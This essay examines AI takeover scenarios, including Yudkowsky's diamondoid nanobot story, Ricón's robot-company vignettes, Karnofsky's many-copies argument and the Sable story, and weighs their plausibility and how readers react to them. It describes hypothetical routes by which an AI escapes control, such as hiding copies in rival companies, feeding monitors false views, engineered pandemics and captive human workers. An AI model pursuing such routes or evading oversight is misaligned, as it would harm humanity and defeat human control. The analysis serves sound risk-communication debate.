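One early step has become easier to believe since 2006. According to Yudkowsky, critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes that proteins fold into. DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold 2 can now predict many of those shapes accurately. This weakens the old objection, although the story requires designing a protein to do a given job, which is a different task. AlphaFold 2 doesn't make the later steps any more likely.

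### Which details the argument needs

*AGI Ruin* uses the story to illustrate Yudkowsky's broader claim that a sufficiently capable AI with some way of influencing the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. To do this, the AI would need a way to turn digital power into physical power, and machinery that runs without humans. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to maintain its computers would soon stop working. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an AI would therefore have reason to wait until it no longer needed them, and that AI chips currently depend on a worldwide economy.

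We can test the other details by removing them. If the machines were made of something other than diamond but could do the same work, the conclusion would still follow. It would also follow without the jet stream, because an AI that controlled self-copying machines could find other ways to move them. The timed strike matters only to the claim that everyone would die at once, and an AI could take over without killing anyone. Yudkowsky also suggests that the machines might join together into tiny rockets or jets. He says "maybe", so the story can come true without this detail, and including it doesn't make the story less probable.

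Speed and secrecy are harder to classify. The commenter who raised the problem of computer maintenance thought that a takeover didn't require nanotechnology. People might come to rely on robots, for example, and a hostile AI could hack many of them at once. Another commenter replied that nanotechnology was essential to the claim that an AI could kill everyone without warning, because building robots and chip factories takes a long time and people would notice. Both can be right, since a fast, hidden route is necessary only for the claim that the takeover would be sudden.

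When people should act depends on how fast a takeover would be. If it would be sudden, the only safe time to act is before anyone builds a dangerous AI. A slower takeover might leave time to change the rules after the first signs of trouble. So a reader convinced by the robot story does not yet have a reason to prepare for a sudden one.

### Why a lower-bound example has to be possible

Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology story his "lower-bound" model of how an AI would kill everyone. He means a lower bound on the AI's ability. If a human can think of a plan that would work, an AI that is much better at planning can do at least as well.

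Suppose you doubt that a chess master could beat you from a certain position. A friend who is weaker than the master finds a series of moves that wins however you reply. This shows that the master can win, even if she would almost certainly choose different moves. But if one of your friend's moves is illegal, the demonstration fails, and the master's skill doesn't repair it.

Many objections to the nanotechnology story are about which method an AI would choose. A critic might say that an AI would sooner use money than proteins, or that it is very unlikely to choose the jet stream. Both may be true, but the argument doesn't depend on what the AI would choose. An objection that no machine could do what the story requires is more serious. If it is correct, the example no longer shows that an AI could take over, just as a sequence of chess moves that includes an illegal one doesn't show that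 a master could win.

"Possible" has to mean that the AI could build the machine with the resources and time it would actually have. A machine that the laws of physics allow but that would take a thousand years to develop is no use to an AI that people could switch off next week.

Probability still matters, because readers may be unsure whether a step is possible. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI could build these machines in time should be only 30% confident that the example works. She can't raise that figure because the AI might choose another plan, since that plan would need its own evidence. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that detailed analysis had found capabilities that definitely looked physically attainable and were enough for his argument. Umbrello and Baum (2018) were more cautious in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, writing that manufacturing with atomic precision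 did not yet exist and "may not be feasible".

### What happened when scientists tried to build with diamond

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) is the most detailed attack on a single step of the story. In it, titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, examines whether anyone could build machines out of diamond atom by atom.

In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a factory that could copy itself. It planned first to develop methods for placing atoms, then to use them to assemble complex structures, and then to run many assemblies at once. It expected to finish these three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory, and as far as titotal could tell, every publication it listed was theoretical or computational.

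One of these papers simulated a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool can't hold atoms by friction, as a hand holds a brick, so it has to bond to them and then break the bond. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and ripping your hand away. In the simulations, a tool tipped with germanium deposited the carbon on the surface only one time in five, and one tipped with silicon never did. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe, though some commenters suggested physical reasons why it might.

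Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team in the collaboration. He had joined after criticising such proposals in a debate in 2004. Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, the researchers couldn't have checked whether they had put an atom in the right place. They moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. As of 2023, he said, nobody had used this kind of equipment to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

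titotal concluded that at the current rate of research such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Believers had already been far too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

This is good evidence that building with diamond is hard and that Yudkowsky once badly underestimated the difficulty, but much weaker evidence about other materials. One commenter pointed out that Drexler had chosen diamond as a difficult test case, so failure with diamond needn't rule out the rest of his designs. Since titotal wrote, researchers have also made progress on one of the steps the Nanofactory Collaboration had failed at. In 2026 they built short carbon chains, though on silicon rather than diamond.

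### Whether a superintelligence could do better

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years, not how much progress humans had made. He gave an 80% chance that a general-purpose diamondoid factory able to copy itself was possible in principle, and 95% if it could be made of any material. titotal gave the diamondoid version at most a 10% chance, but was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was possible, though titotal had no idea how much more impressive.

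Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance we would actually see some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and about a 5% chance we would see a diamondoid one. By his estimates, specifying the material makes this part of the story ten times less probable, and the argument doesn't need that detail.

The two disagreed more seriously about experiments. titotal expected laboratory work to slow an AI down, because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. An AI that hired people would have to work at their speed, and one that didn't would first need an automated laboratory, which would take people and probably several years to build. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them might build one in a year or two.

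That reply changes the story considerably. In *AGI Ruin*, the AI starts with an internet connection and one unwitting helper. An AI that commands a nation already has a great deal of physical power, so the story no longer needs nanotechnology to explain how the AI got it, though nanotechnology could still explain how the AI later managed without people. Kokotajlo also dropped the requirement of secrecy. By then the argument was mostly about politics, with titotal doubting that a whole nation would keep quiet or that a million superintelligences would cooperate.

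Other commenters debated whether enough thinking could make experiments unnecessary. One imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, working on the problem for a billion years with limited computing power and almost no experiments. The commenter gave them about a 40% chance of success. Another insisted that nobody could get such machines right without new laboratory work. Yudkowsky's original timetable requires thinking to replace nearly all experiments, because a week leaves very little time for failed ones. A story that allowed ten years would depend much less on this, but people would have more time to notice what was happening.

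### Replacing the mechanism

Some readers thought titotal's findings about diamond made no difference, because an AI could use something else. One wrote that highly engineered bacteria would be enough to kill everything. Bacteria already exist and copy themselves, so Moriarty's trouble with diamond doesn't apply to them.

But in Yudkowsky's story the machines both kill people and provide the AI with infrastructure that works without them. A deadly microbe might kill people, but it couldn't make computer chips or repair a power station. To replace nanotechnology completely, the AI would also need robots or organisms that could build things. Developing either would probably take time and experiments, so titotal's objection about the pace of laboratory work applies here too. Another commenter doubted that engineered bacteria would escape detection or that an AI could time their effects reliably.

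Someone else objected to the replacement itself and compared it to a warning about a ship. Alice keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, who knows about boilers, explains why they are safe. Alice then says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She may be right, but her listeners should notice that she has changed her reason, and they should be at least somewhat less confident in her prediction.

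A defender replied that the real warning was about a saboteur, and that exploding boilers were only one example of how someone could sabotage a ship. Learning that the boilers were safe would not measurably change the defender's estimate of the chance that the ship would sink. The objector asked what would happen if the defenders offered their ten best examples and all ten failed. That ought to lower anyone's estimate, so one failure should lower it a little.

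The objector is right about the direction, but the size of the change depends on how often the reader expected proposed routes to work. Suppose she is 80% sure that a superintelligence would have plenty of workable routes to physical power. She expects half of the routes people propose to work if that is true, and one in ten if it is false. If the routes succeed or fail independently in either case, her 80% should fall to about 69% after one route fails and to about 1% after ten fail.

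She might instead treat the proposals as rough guesses, of which 90% would fail even if workable routes were plentiful and 95% would fail if they weren't. One failure would then lower her estimate only from 80% to 79%, and ten would lower it to 70%. A defender can reasonably take this view of the nanotechnology story, but then the story only ever raised the probability of the general claim by about one percentage point.

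Yudkowsky has a good answer to the charge that he changed his reason after losing an argument. He had already written in the 2008 chapter that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another, and he had allowed for other kinds of rapid infrastructure. Replacing diamond with another strong material is therefore fair, since the new machines would do the same jobs and titotal's evidence is mainly about diamond. Replacing nanotechnology with bacteria is fair only if the claim is that an AI could kill a great many people, because it doesn't show that an AI could suddenly do without humanity. A writer who switches to robots and a timetable of decades can still defend the general claim, but no longer the claim of a sudden takeover.

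The claim becomes untestable if its defenders answer every failed mechanism with a new one, or say that a superintelligence would think of something. Critics can instead test what all the mechanisms need. A commenter who thought titotal's evidence missed the point suggested looking for physical limits that would rule out many designs at once, such as the energy needed to form chemical bonds at very small scales. Evidence that every fast route requires long, conspicuous experiments would also count against a sudden takeover, whatever the machines were made of. Defenders could say in advance which findings of this kind would change their minds.

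Secrecy makes these claims harder to test. When commenters argued for bacteria, one said that explaining which kinds could be dangerous would itself be dangerous. Another joked that he knew how to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't reveal that either. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for a weapon, but outsiders then can't check whether the step is possible. One commenter proposed that both sides choose a sceptic with the relevant expertise to examine such claims in private.

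## What readers said the nanotechnology story did to them

Nobody has run an experiment on the nanotechnology story, but some readers have described how they reacted to it. leplen did so in the 2013 post *For FAI*, accusing people of using nanotechnology to make the future sound more plausible. (FAI means "friendly AI", or AI that is safe for humanity.) The post drew 118 comments, from enthusiasts as well as sceptics.

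leplen was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science and thought the story skipped all the hard parts. To build things atom by atom, an AI would have to break and remake strong bonds among a huge number of particles, whose behaviour is extremely difficult to calculate. leplen compared this to making any Lego model you like by shaking a box of bricks while blindfolded. Seeing a writer pass over such problems set off leplen's "crackpot alarm". Physicists, leplen feared, would class the writer with "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics".

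By then leplen had read many of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and was inclined to trust him. Had leplen first encountered the leap from clever computers to nanobots, leplen would have dismissed the whole movement as science fiction and been very hard to win back. leplen was still nervous about showing this literature to colleagues, and saw no need to take that risk when an AI could take power through ordinary politics.

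### Burdensome and absurd

A commenter agreed that nanotechnology was unnecessary, both because it was a burdensome detail and because it was "needlessly science-fictional and likely to trigger absurdity heuristics". Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which argues for takeover stories with less science fiction, mistakenly credits these words to leplen, but they are a second reader's opinion.

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd. It often works well, since most people who announce online that they have overturned physics are wrong, but it also leads people to reject true claims that sound odd. leplen gave an example from quantum mechanics, where you can find the lowest energy of a group of atoms exactly without knowing their wave function, the mathematical description physicists would normally start from. This was proved about fifty years ago, but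 leplen expected that a writer who stated it without a citation would confuse patient readers and lose others.

A detail that sounds absurd can make readers distrust a writer, whether or not it is burdensome. One commenter defended the nanotechnology story as a lower-bound example. That reasonably answers the charge of burdensome detail, but a physicist who has already stopped reading won't see it.

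Yudkowsky replied to leplen by recommending *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, and said that this discussion had already taken place. leplen answered that Yudkowsky might consider the matter settled, but his audience didn't. leplen said nanotechnology might make the danger of AI more convincing to people who already believed in nanotechnology and less convincing to everyone else, but didn't know which effect was larger.

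Yudkowsky then complained about critics who call an idea unsupported and, when shown the support, say it is still bad publicity. leplen replied that publicity had been the subject all along. The original post had raised both objections, so Yudkowsky's complaint was partly fair. But nanotechnology could be bad publicity even if Drexler was right about the physics.

The comments support leplen's view that the example was a distraction. People had come to discuss how to explain the danger of AI, but much of the discussion was about whether nanotechnology would work, which leplen "deeply" regretted. One person calculated that self-copying machines the size of a Greyhound bus could cover the Earth in 44 weeks. A follow-up to *For FAI*, dated 29 June 2013, was about how probable molecular nanotechnology was.

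### Whether readers' reactions should matter

A few days into the discussion, one commenter objected that leplen was confusing what would persuade people with what was true. leplen had described one person's reaction as though most people would share it. The commenter argued that even if they did, their discomfort would not show that the machines were impossible.

The commenter also considered what would happen if campaigners dropped nanotechnology from their warnings and it turned out to be a real danger. If the same precautions worked against an AI with or without nanotechnology, leaving it out would do no harm. But if nanotechnology called for stricter precautions, the campaign might have recruited people who would oppose them. For example, someone who joined because of a story about rigged elections might support better election security but see no reason to restrict automated laboratories.

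This is a good argument against choosing a story only for its popularity. But an expert's discomfort may come from knowledge, so it can be some evidence about what is true. Another commenter wrote that people with experience of chemistry very commonly find molecular nanotechnology preposterous, because ordinary chemical synthesis really is like shaking leplen's box of bricks. Drexler proposed to replace that method with machines that put each piece in place. A chemist's discomfort may come from knowing why Drexler's method would fail, or just from being used to a different one.

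### Readers who found the story convincing

In the 2013 discussion, one defender of the story said that many people dismiss the danger because they think an AI is only a computer and will always need humans. The defender said nanotechnology gives these people an "obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse" and called it "a powerful educational tool", adding that better arguments took longer to explain.

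Someone objected that a writer whose bad argument is refuted loses all credibility. The defender replied that critics could say only that nanotechnology might be impossible, and that one could then ask them whether they would bet the human species on that. This reply overlooks the reader leplen had described, who would leave without refuting anything.

Another commenter quoted the physicist John Cramer, who wrote that nanotechnology would reduce any manufacturing problem to "what is essentially a software problem". A reader who accepts this would expect an AI that is very good at software to be able to make almost anything, even without hands. For that reader, nanotechnology explains how an AI could turn intelligence into physical power, while leplen saw it as something added for effect.

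Other readers were convinced by the example of living cells, which are molecular machines that copy themselves, so some such machines must be possible. A biologist replied that cells are a poor model for Drexler's designs, since they work in water, use a few dozen kinds of building block and make errors at every step. Someone else pointed out that jets fly without being much like birds. Both sides accepted the facts about cells but disagreed about how far engineers could improve on cells.

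Yudkowsky used the same comparison in another LessWrong discussion. A reader who had always assumed that this kind of nanotechnology stood for some unknown future technology asked how confident he was that it was physically possible. Yudkowsky answered that "we basically know it's possible" to build things that are to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds. He suggested that there should perhaps be an introduction for people who hadn't grown up reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* at twelve or *Nanosystems* at twenty. If people who find the story natural usually have that background, they had accepted its most doubtful step years before they heard it. A commenter in 2013 similarly wrote that the community took nanotechnology for granted, along with cryonics and other futuristic ideas.

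Some people who had long been familiar with nanotechnology still weren't convinced by the story. One commenter, who had tried to make a career in the field from about 1997 to 2003, thought that Drexler had the physics right but that an AI would need longer to build such machines than Yudkowsky expected, and wanted readers to be less sure how an AI could take over. Another, who was 27 when *Engines of Creation* appeared in 1986, recalled Drexler's suggestion that people of about that age might live to see medicine reverse their ageing. At 53, the commenter had seen no sign of it and compared belief in the technology to an apocalyptic religion.

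None of the defenders in the 2013 discussion said that the nanotechnology story had changed their own mind about AI. They explained why they believed in nanotechnology or why they expected the story to persuade other people. leplen did describe a personal reaction, but the most damaging part was a guess that leplen would have dismissed the whole subject if they had read things in a different order.

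### Sceptics who blamed nanotechnology

The reader who had questioned Yudkowsky also reported seeing several social media posts by people explaining their scepticism about AI risk. A key reason they gave for rejecting the whole argument was that Yudkowsky "makes crazy leaps of faith about nanotech". If the report is accurate, these people went further than leplen, who disliked the example but still accepted the general claim.

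But people don't always hold a belief for the reasons they give. Someone who rejects the case for AI risk on several grounds may write about nanotechnology because it is the easiest part to mock.

*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023, offers sceptics a takeover story without nanotechnology. Skynet is the AI that wages war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges while showing their operators false readings. The post responds to people, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubted that a hostile AI could end the human race. It argues that an AI would not need "magical" technologies, because a good strategist could succeed with drones, cyberweapons, engineered viruses and robots. Its examples are the conquistadors, who defeated the Aztecs with a few ordinary advantages,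 and humans, who are wiping out chimpanzees without trying.

In the post's story, an AI adviser gains control of the company that runs it and secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems. It keeps supplying all the companies with advances and persuades one of them to let it build helpful robots, which gradually take over the work that keeps the economy going. The AI controls what people see when they try to monitor it. By then it can easily kill people, perhaps with a virus and military drones, or with robot butlers armed with knives.

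One reader, who lived in China and was new to the subject, welcomed a story with parts they could understand. The thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips had seemed "other worldly" to them. But they knew what it was like to live behind China's internet firewall, and could easily imagine the harm if an AI cut people off from information, payments and power.

Other readers were less impressed. One thought that detailed examples involving nanobots, viruses or advanced psychological warfare might "further alienate" people who didn't already believe such things possible, and preferred to point out how easily food production and supply chains could fail. Another found both this story and Yudkowsky's "far too fairy tale like" and suggested instead a lethal, vaccine-resistant virus, which they said any competent virologist could make with a local laboratory and a few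 million dollars.

This drew the sort of objection that nanotechnology usually gets. Someone replied that virologists can't do that, because they can't use a computer to predict how a virus will behave and would have to test each change. The critic added that a virus that killed 90% of the people it infected would be much harder to make than one that killed 50%, and that people would stop travelling if it spread. The critic thought the supposedly ordinary example left out all the hard parts of virology, much as leplen thought the nanotechnology story left out the hard parts of chemistry. Replacing nanotechnology may therefore change which experts object without reducing how many do.

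A LessWrong writer thought the nanotechnology story made the AI seem too human, like an evil scientist with a very high IQ, whereas leplen thought it sounded like magic. The writer had noticed Yudkowsky telling the story on the podcast *Bankless* and many people repeating it on Twitter, and proposed another replacement, the "ML Inferno" (ML stands for machine learning). In this version, an AI spreads like a wildfire and exploits every opportunity at once. It uses every security flaw, bribes every corrupt politician and releases every deadly disease. The writer hoped readers would then think of AI as a natural disaster instead of a villain who hates them.

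The writer thought the nanotechnology story was more probable than the inferno, but recommended the inferno because it was more "representative" of how an AI would behave. This openly trades probability for a better explanation, which can be sensible when teaching. The writer cited the conjunction fallacy to support the ranking, but the conjunction rule can't rank these two stories because neither contains the other. The writer also describes the post as entirely speculative and reports no test on readers.

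### Yudkowsky and the pandemic story

When someone in a later LessWrong exchange suggested pandemics as an alternative to nanotechnology, Yudkowsky said a pandemic was not a "locally valid substitute step" in his argument, because a virus would not give the AI the factories it needs to manage without people. Algae might, because they are already tiny, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. If an AI could redesign algae to build enough computing hardware, it could keep running after everyone was dead.

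Yudkowsky conceded that it might be possible, and even better, to make his argument without any technology more advanced than biology. But he worried that people would then think in terms of "Hollywood movie plots" in which the heroes defeat the pandemic and hunt down the AI's hidden base. He wanted them to understand that the story was only a lower bound, and that in real life "you just fall over dead".

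One person replied that they sometimes told a different story to people who were very sceptical about nanotechnology but insisted on a concrete example. In it, there is a pandemic and the AI controls the only treatment, which delays death without curing the disease. The AI can therefore keep a small, carefully chosen group of people alive and make them maintain its computers and start building new infrastructure while everyone else dies. This version had "maybe" been more convincing and seemed less like science fiction, though the person had tried it on fewer than ten people.

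The captive workers answer Yudkowsky's first objection, since they keep the computers running until the AI can manage without human labor. They also complicate the story, because the AI now has to develop a treatment, control its supply and prevent a rebellion. The takeover is also no longer sudden for the survivors.

On the second objection, the respondent agreed that the pandemic story sounded more like a film in which humans might win. But in their experience, more people could see that a real pandemic needn't end like a film than would accept a story with any hint of Drexler's nanotechnology. They preferred a main example that didn't require taking a side in another fierce argument about future technology.

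The person who had suggested pandemics understood why Yudkowsky might want to avoid the response that humanity will be fine if it watches out for biological hazards. But they pointed out that nanomachines make some people think of Hollywood too. Another participant preferred to combine several engineered pandemics with ordinary robots that would keep the AI running. Listeners might think people could defend against this, but the participant considered that a smaller problem than listeners believing the main danger was far-fetched science fiction.

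One comment on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* shows that Yudkowsky's worry had some basis. After reading how the AI used robot factories, drones and laboratories, a commenter took the story as a concession that governments should regulate dangerous uses of AI rather than intelligence itself. The commenter argued that if people kept control of the factories and weapons, the AI could never reach the stage of killing everyone. The story was clear enough for this reader to look for the point at which humans could stop the takeover. Yudkowsky would call that a misunderstanding, though someone who expects a slow takeover might call it a useful response.

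### Who took part and who didn't

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who were already reading long discussions about AI risk, so it probably underrepresents the readers whom the story put off most. Anyone who saw the word "nanobots" and left for good is missing, as leplen would have been if the story had come before the essays on reasoning. The testimony may also leave out people whom the story convinced at once, since they would have had little reason to argue about whether it was a good example.

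leplen thought that if nanotechnology was controversial even on LessWrong, where people tend to like futuristic ideas, it was probably less popular elsewhere. That is a reasonable inference about belief in nanotechnology. It doesn't show how many people would reject the general claim because of it.

The respondent who tried the pandemic story provided the only test of two stories on actual listeners. The conditions strongly favoured the pandemic story because the listeners were already highly sceptical about nanotechnology, so almost any other example might have done better. Nanotechnology might have been more persuasive to people who found the pandemic implausible.

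The sample is also very small. Suppose nine people had heard both stories and seven preferred the pandemic. If the stories were equally convincing and each preference were a coin toss, at least seven people would still choose the pandemic about 9% of the time. The respondent didn't report how many people preferred it, or whether any of them became more worried about AI. No comparison group heard only the general claim, so even a clear preference for the pandemic wouldn't show whether these listeners needed a story at all.

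## How scenario writers keep a story concrete without depending on it

A writer who wants to give sceptics like leplen a concrete story can start by leaving out whatever they are likely to dispute. José Luis Ricón tried this in a 2022 essay on his website, Nintil. He had found plenty of writing about why an AI might have harmful goals, but much less about how it would defeat humanity. Writers who did explain this often relied on advanced nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion or recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself to become more capable. Ricón found such stories hard to judge because he kept suspecting that physical limits would get in the way.

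Ricón wrote his essay as though the pessimists about technology were right. Nobody can build nanotechnology that does more than living cells already do. The AI can't improve itself much, and it manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. It still thinks quickly, remembers everything and makes plans too complex for people to work out in time. Ricón compares it to Google's whole workforce, if its members could share thoughts telepathically, remember as much as they liked and think 100 times faster. He thinks that would be enough to threaten humanity's existence, given time.

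The essay then sketches several vignettes of the future. In one, the AI uses a stolen identity to open a company online. It hires a chief of staff who never meets the supposed founder, a reclusive engineer spending an inheritance on building robots. It also invents colleagues on the company's internal chat, so that the real staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Once the robots are good enough, the factory can run without human workers.

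Some steps in these vignettes have their own evidence. As evidence that an AI could raise money by hacking, Ricón cites an American oil pipeline that paid hackers about $5 million in 2021 and a meat-packing company that paid $11 million. A reader who asks Yudkowsky's question, "How do we know this detail?", will find evidence for the hacking but not for the robots.

### The fewest premises that carry the conclusion

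Ricón's rule is that an argument should use only the premises it needs to establish its conclusion. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ricón added that the premises have to be more plausible than the conclusion.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a hostile AI could defeat humanity. She reads an argument that depends on nanotechnology, and thinks there is a 5% chance that all its premises are true. If the argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as its premises taken together, so her estimate only has to be at least 5%, which it already is. If she thought there was a 40% chance that all the premises of a more modest argument were true, she would have to raise her estimate to at least 40% or reconsider the premises.

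Modest premises are also easier for readers to check. Someone who doubts that nanotechnology could work might have to read Drexler's *Nanosystems* to find out. Ricón, who hadn't read the book himself, expects most people would rather keep thinking the danger is imaginary than read it.

Ricón's assumptions also let him accept many common objections. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, cites the computer scientist Ramez Naam's point that an AI with a design for a better chip would still need factories, energy and time to manufacture it. This is a good objection to rapid self-improvement, which Ricón's AI doesn't rely on.

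Ricón goes further than leaving nanotechnology out and assumes it is impossible. Taken literally, that assumption is one more detail that lowers the probability of his stories. But the robot company could succeed whether or not nanotechnology is possible, so the story doesn't need this assumption.

Ricón's argument does need some other assumptions: that people build a general AI, that efforts to make it safe fail, and that it has the explicit goal of making the Earth uninhabitable. He makes them so he can study how dangerous such a system would be without having to argue about its motives. The vignettes therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that an AI would have those motives, however convincing the robot company is.

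Replacing an extraordinary ability with ordinary ones can also make a story longer. Ricón's AI needs people's cooperation until it has enough robots to do without them. Ricón isn't sure anyone could design good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. He expects somebody would eventually notice the factory, so the AI might spread production across several countries and defend its sites with anti-aircraft weapons, perhaps obtained through bribery.

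Each of these steps may be easier to believe than nanotechnology, but there are more of them. A story that depends on one step with a 10% chance is slightly more probable than a story that depends on five steps with a 60% chance each, which comes to about 8%. Ricón thinks his restricted version is more likely than a rapid takeover by nanobots. He may be right, but the conjunction rule can't settle it, because he replaces the nanobots with other steps instead of just removing them.

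### Human-level AIs in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set aside a different premise, superintelligence, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposed that each AI could do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argued that such AIs could still win because there would be so many of them.

His estimate relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that whoever built the first human-level AI could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

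Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. A reader can see why that would be worrying without believing in any new technology except the AI itself. Like Ricón, Karnofsky sets aside the question of motive, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity.

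Ricón agreed with the conclusion but not with the number of copies. In an appendix to his Nintil essay, he pointed out that running a model also takes memory, and tested the reasoning on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He assumed OpenAI had trained it on 1,024 chips, which could hold only about 90 copies at a time. Even if better methods multiplied that by 100, there would be thousands of copies, not hundreds of millions. His count probably understates how much work the copies could do, since one copy in memory can handle many tasks at once.

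Ricón also thought the argument didn't need "several hundred million" AIs. One system with human-level skills, great speed and a perfect memory would worry him enough. By his own rule, the number is a premise to drop, because it is unnecessary and gives critics something to refute. But Karnofsky needs many AIs because he doesn't assume that each one is much better than a person. Someone who doubts that an AI could plan far better than people might find Karnofsky's version more convincing.

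### Telling more than one story

Both writers also avoid relying on a single plot. The robot company is one of Ricón's vignettes. In another, the AI finds a senior person in the American nuclear chain of command in a department store's customer records and arranges for someone to steal that person's phone. Others involve drone attacks on military leaders, or malicious software hidden in weapons while a contractor is building them. A reader who thinks the phone theft would fail can still take the robot company story seriously.

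Comparing several stories can also show what they share. After writing his, Ricón concluded that an AI without nanotechnology needs either human cooperation or many general-purpose robots. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky found that his AIs would need at least one headquarters, a property where they could run computers and factories without people shutting them down. They might get it by recruiting or threatening people, making a deal with a government, or secretly using a company's computers while appearing to work for it. Checking who really controls large groups of computers, for example, could help against several of these routes.

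A set of stories may be less varied than it looks. All of Ricón's vignettes are about an AI that escapes control and acts against humanity. He deliberately leaves out stories in which people gradually hand over control to AI systems.

Karnofsky partly avoids this problem by dividing the future into two cases, one where people create a huge population of AIs and one where they move slowly and create few. In the first, AIs work throughout the economy and may already operate robots and weapons. In the second, he thinks the danger could be even greater, because a single AI could make many copies of itself with little competition for computers.

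A division like this is stronger than a list of examples because one of the two cases has to happen. Suppose a reader thinks a takeover has a 10% chance if people create many AIs and a 15% chance if they create few. Her overall estimate must then be between 10% and 15%, however likely she thinks each case is. Karnofsky can therefore leave open which case will happen, as long as he makes a good argument for both.

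Writing several stories also leaves less room for each. Ricón covers the phone theft in a few sentences, and that vignette ends with stolen information, well short of humans losing control. A sceptic could reasonably say that he has described only the start of several takeovers. Ricón seems to have recognised this, since he thought a report developing the scenarios further could be useful, and recommended detailed war games of an AI takeover.

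The experiments on unpacking suggest that more examples may not make readers more confident. A writer might do better with two well-developed stories that differ in important ways than with ten sketches.

### Sable, the story marked as an example

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell one long takeover story and try to limit how much depends on it. The title states the outcome flatly, but they call the part containing the story "One Extinction Scenario". According to SuperSummary's study guide, the story opens in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. Sable eventually wipes out humanity with an engineered disease that The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, calls a "mega-cancer".

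The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, said the story comes with appropriate caveats that it is only an example and nobody can know for sure. This is consistent with the conjunction rule, because the claim in the book's title could still be true even if a doctor showed that the disease in the story was impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares would just need a different example.

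Despite the caveats, The Spectator treated the fiction as one of the book's faults. Its reviewer called the argument urgent but "not well developed", then turned immediately to Yudkowsky's fan fiction writing, the parables that open the chapters and the "sci-fi scenario" in the middle. The reviewer also joked that the AI's first targets are "AI researchers, of course". A reader could come away thinking that the case for AI catastrophe is mainly a story about cancer.

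Other reviewers concentrated on the argument, and their criticisms don't depend on how Sable kills people. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained about examples that don't quite make sense and premises that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that they never establish that a capable AI must come to want things.

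The reviewer at Changing Lanes later acknowledged some evidence for the missing premise. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. The reviewer thought this might be a sign that AIs were starting to want things. A more realistic disease in the Sable story would not have answered this reviewer's objection.

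These reviews suggest that the caveats worked better than a sceptic might expect, although professional reviewers probably read caveats more carefully than most people do. The reviews also show a drawback of calling a story only an example. If the conclusion doesn't depend on the Sable story, the story can't support it much, so the support has to come from the rest of the book. Collier and the reviewer at Changing Lanes thought that support was weak.

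Even if writers say that the route is only an example, their story can still contain disputed premises about the AI itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI Sable has a more human-like long-term memory than earlier systems and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel. The video channel AI in Context used Ricón's method when it retold the story, and left out both features. According to its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the channel wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, without any major breakthrough in how AI systems work, and didn't mean the changes as a criticism of the book's realism.

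### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares are firm about how a conflict with a superintelligence would end but vague about the route, because they expect the outcome to be easy to predict and the details to be impossible. They often illustrate this with chess. If you play against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, you can be almost certain you will lose. But you can't predict all its moves, because if you could, you would be able to play as well as it does.

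Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a stronger version of the idea, people can't imagine the kind of thing a superintelligence would do. Someone in the tenth century who tried to list every way of cooling a room would not have thought of air conditioning, and might not have understood an air conditioner if they saw one.

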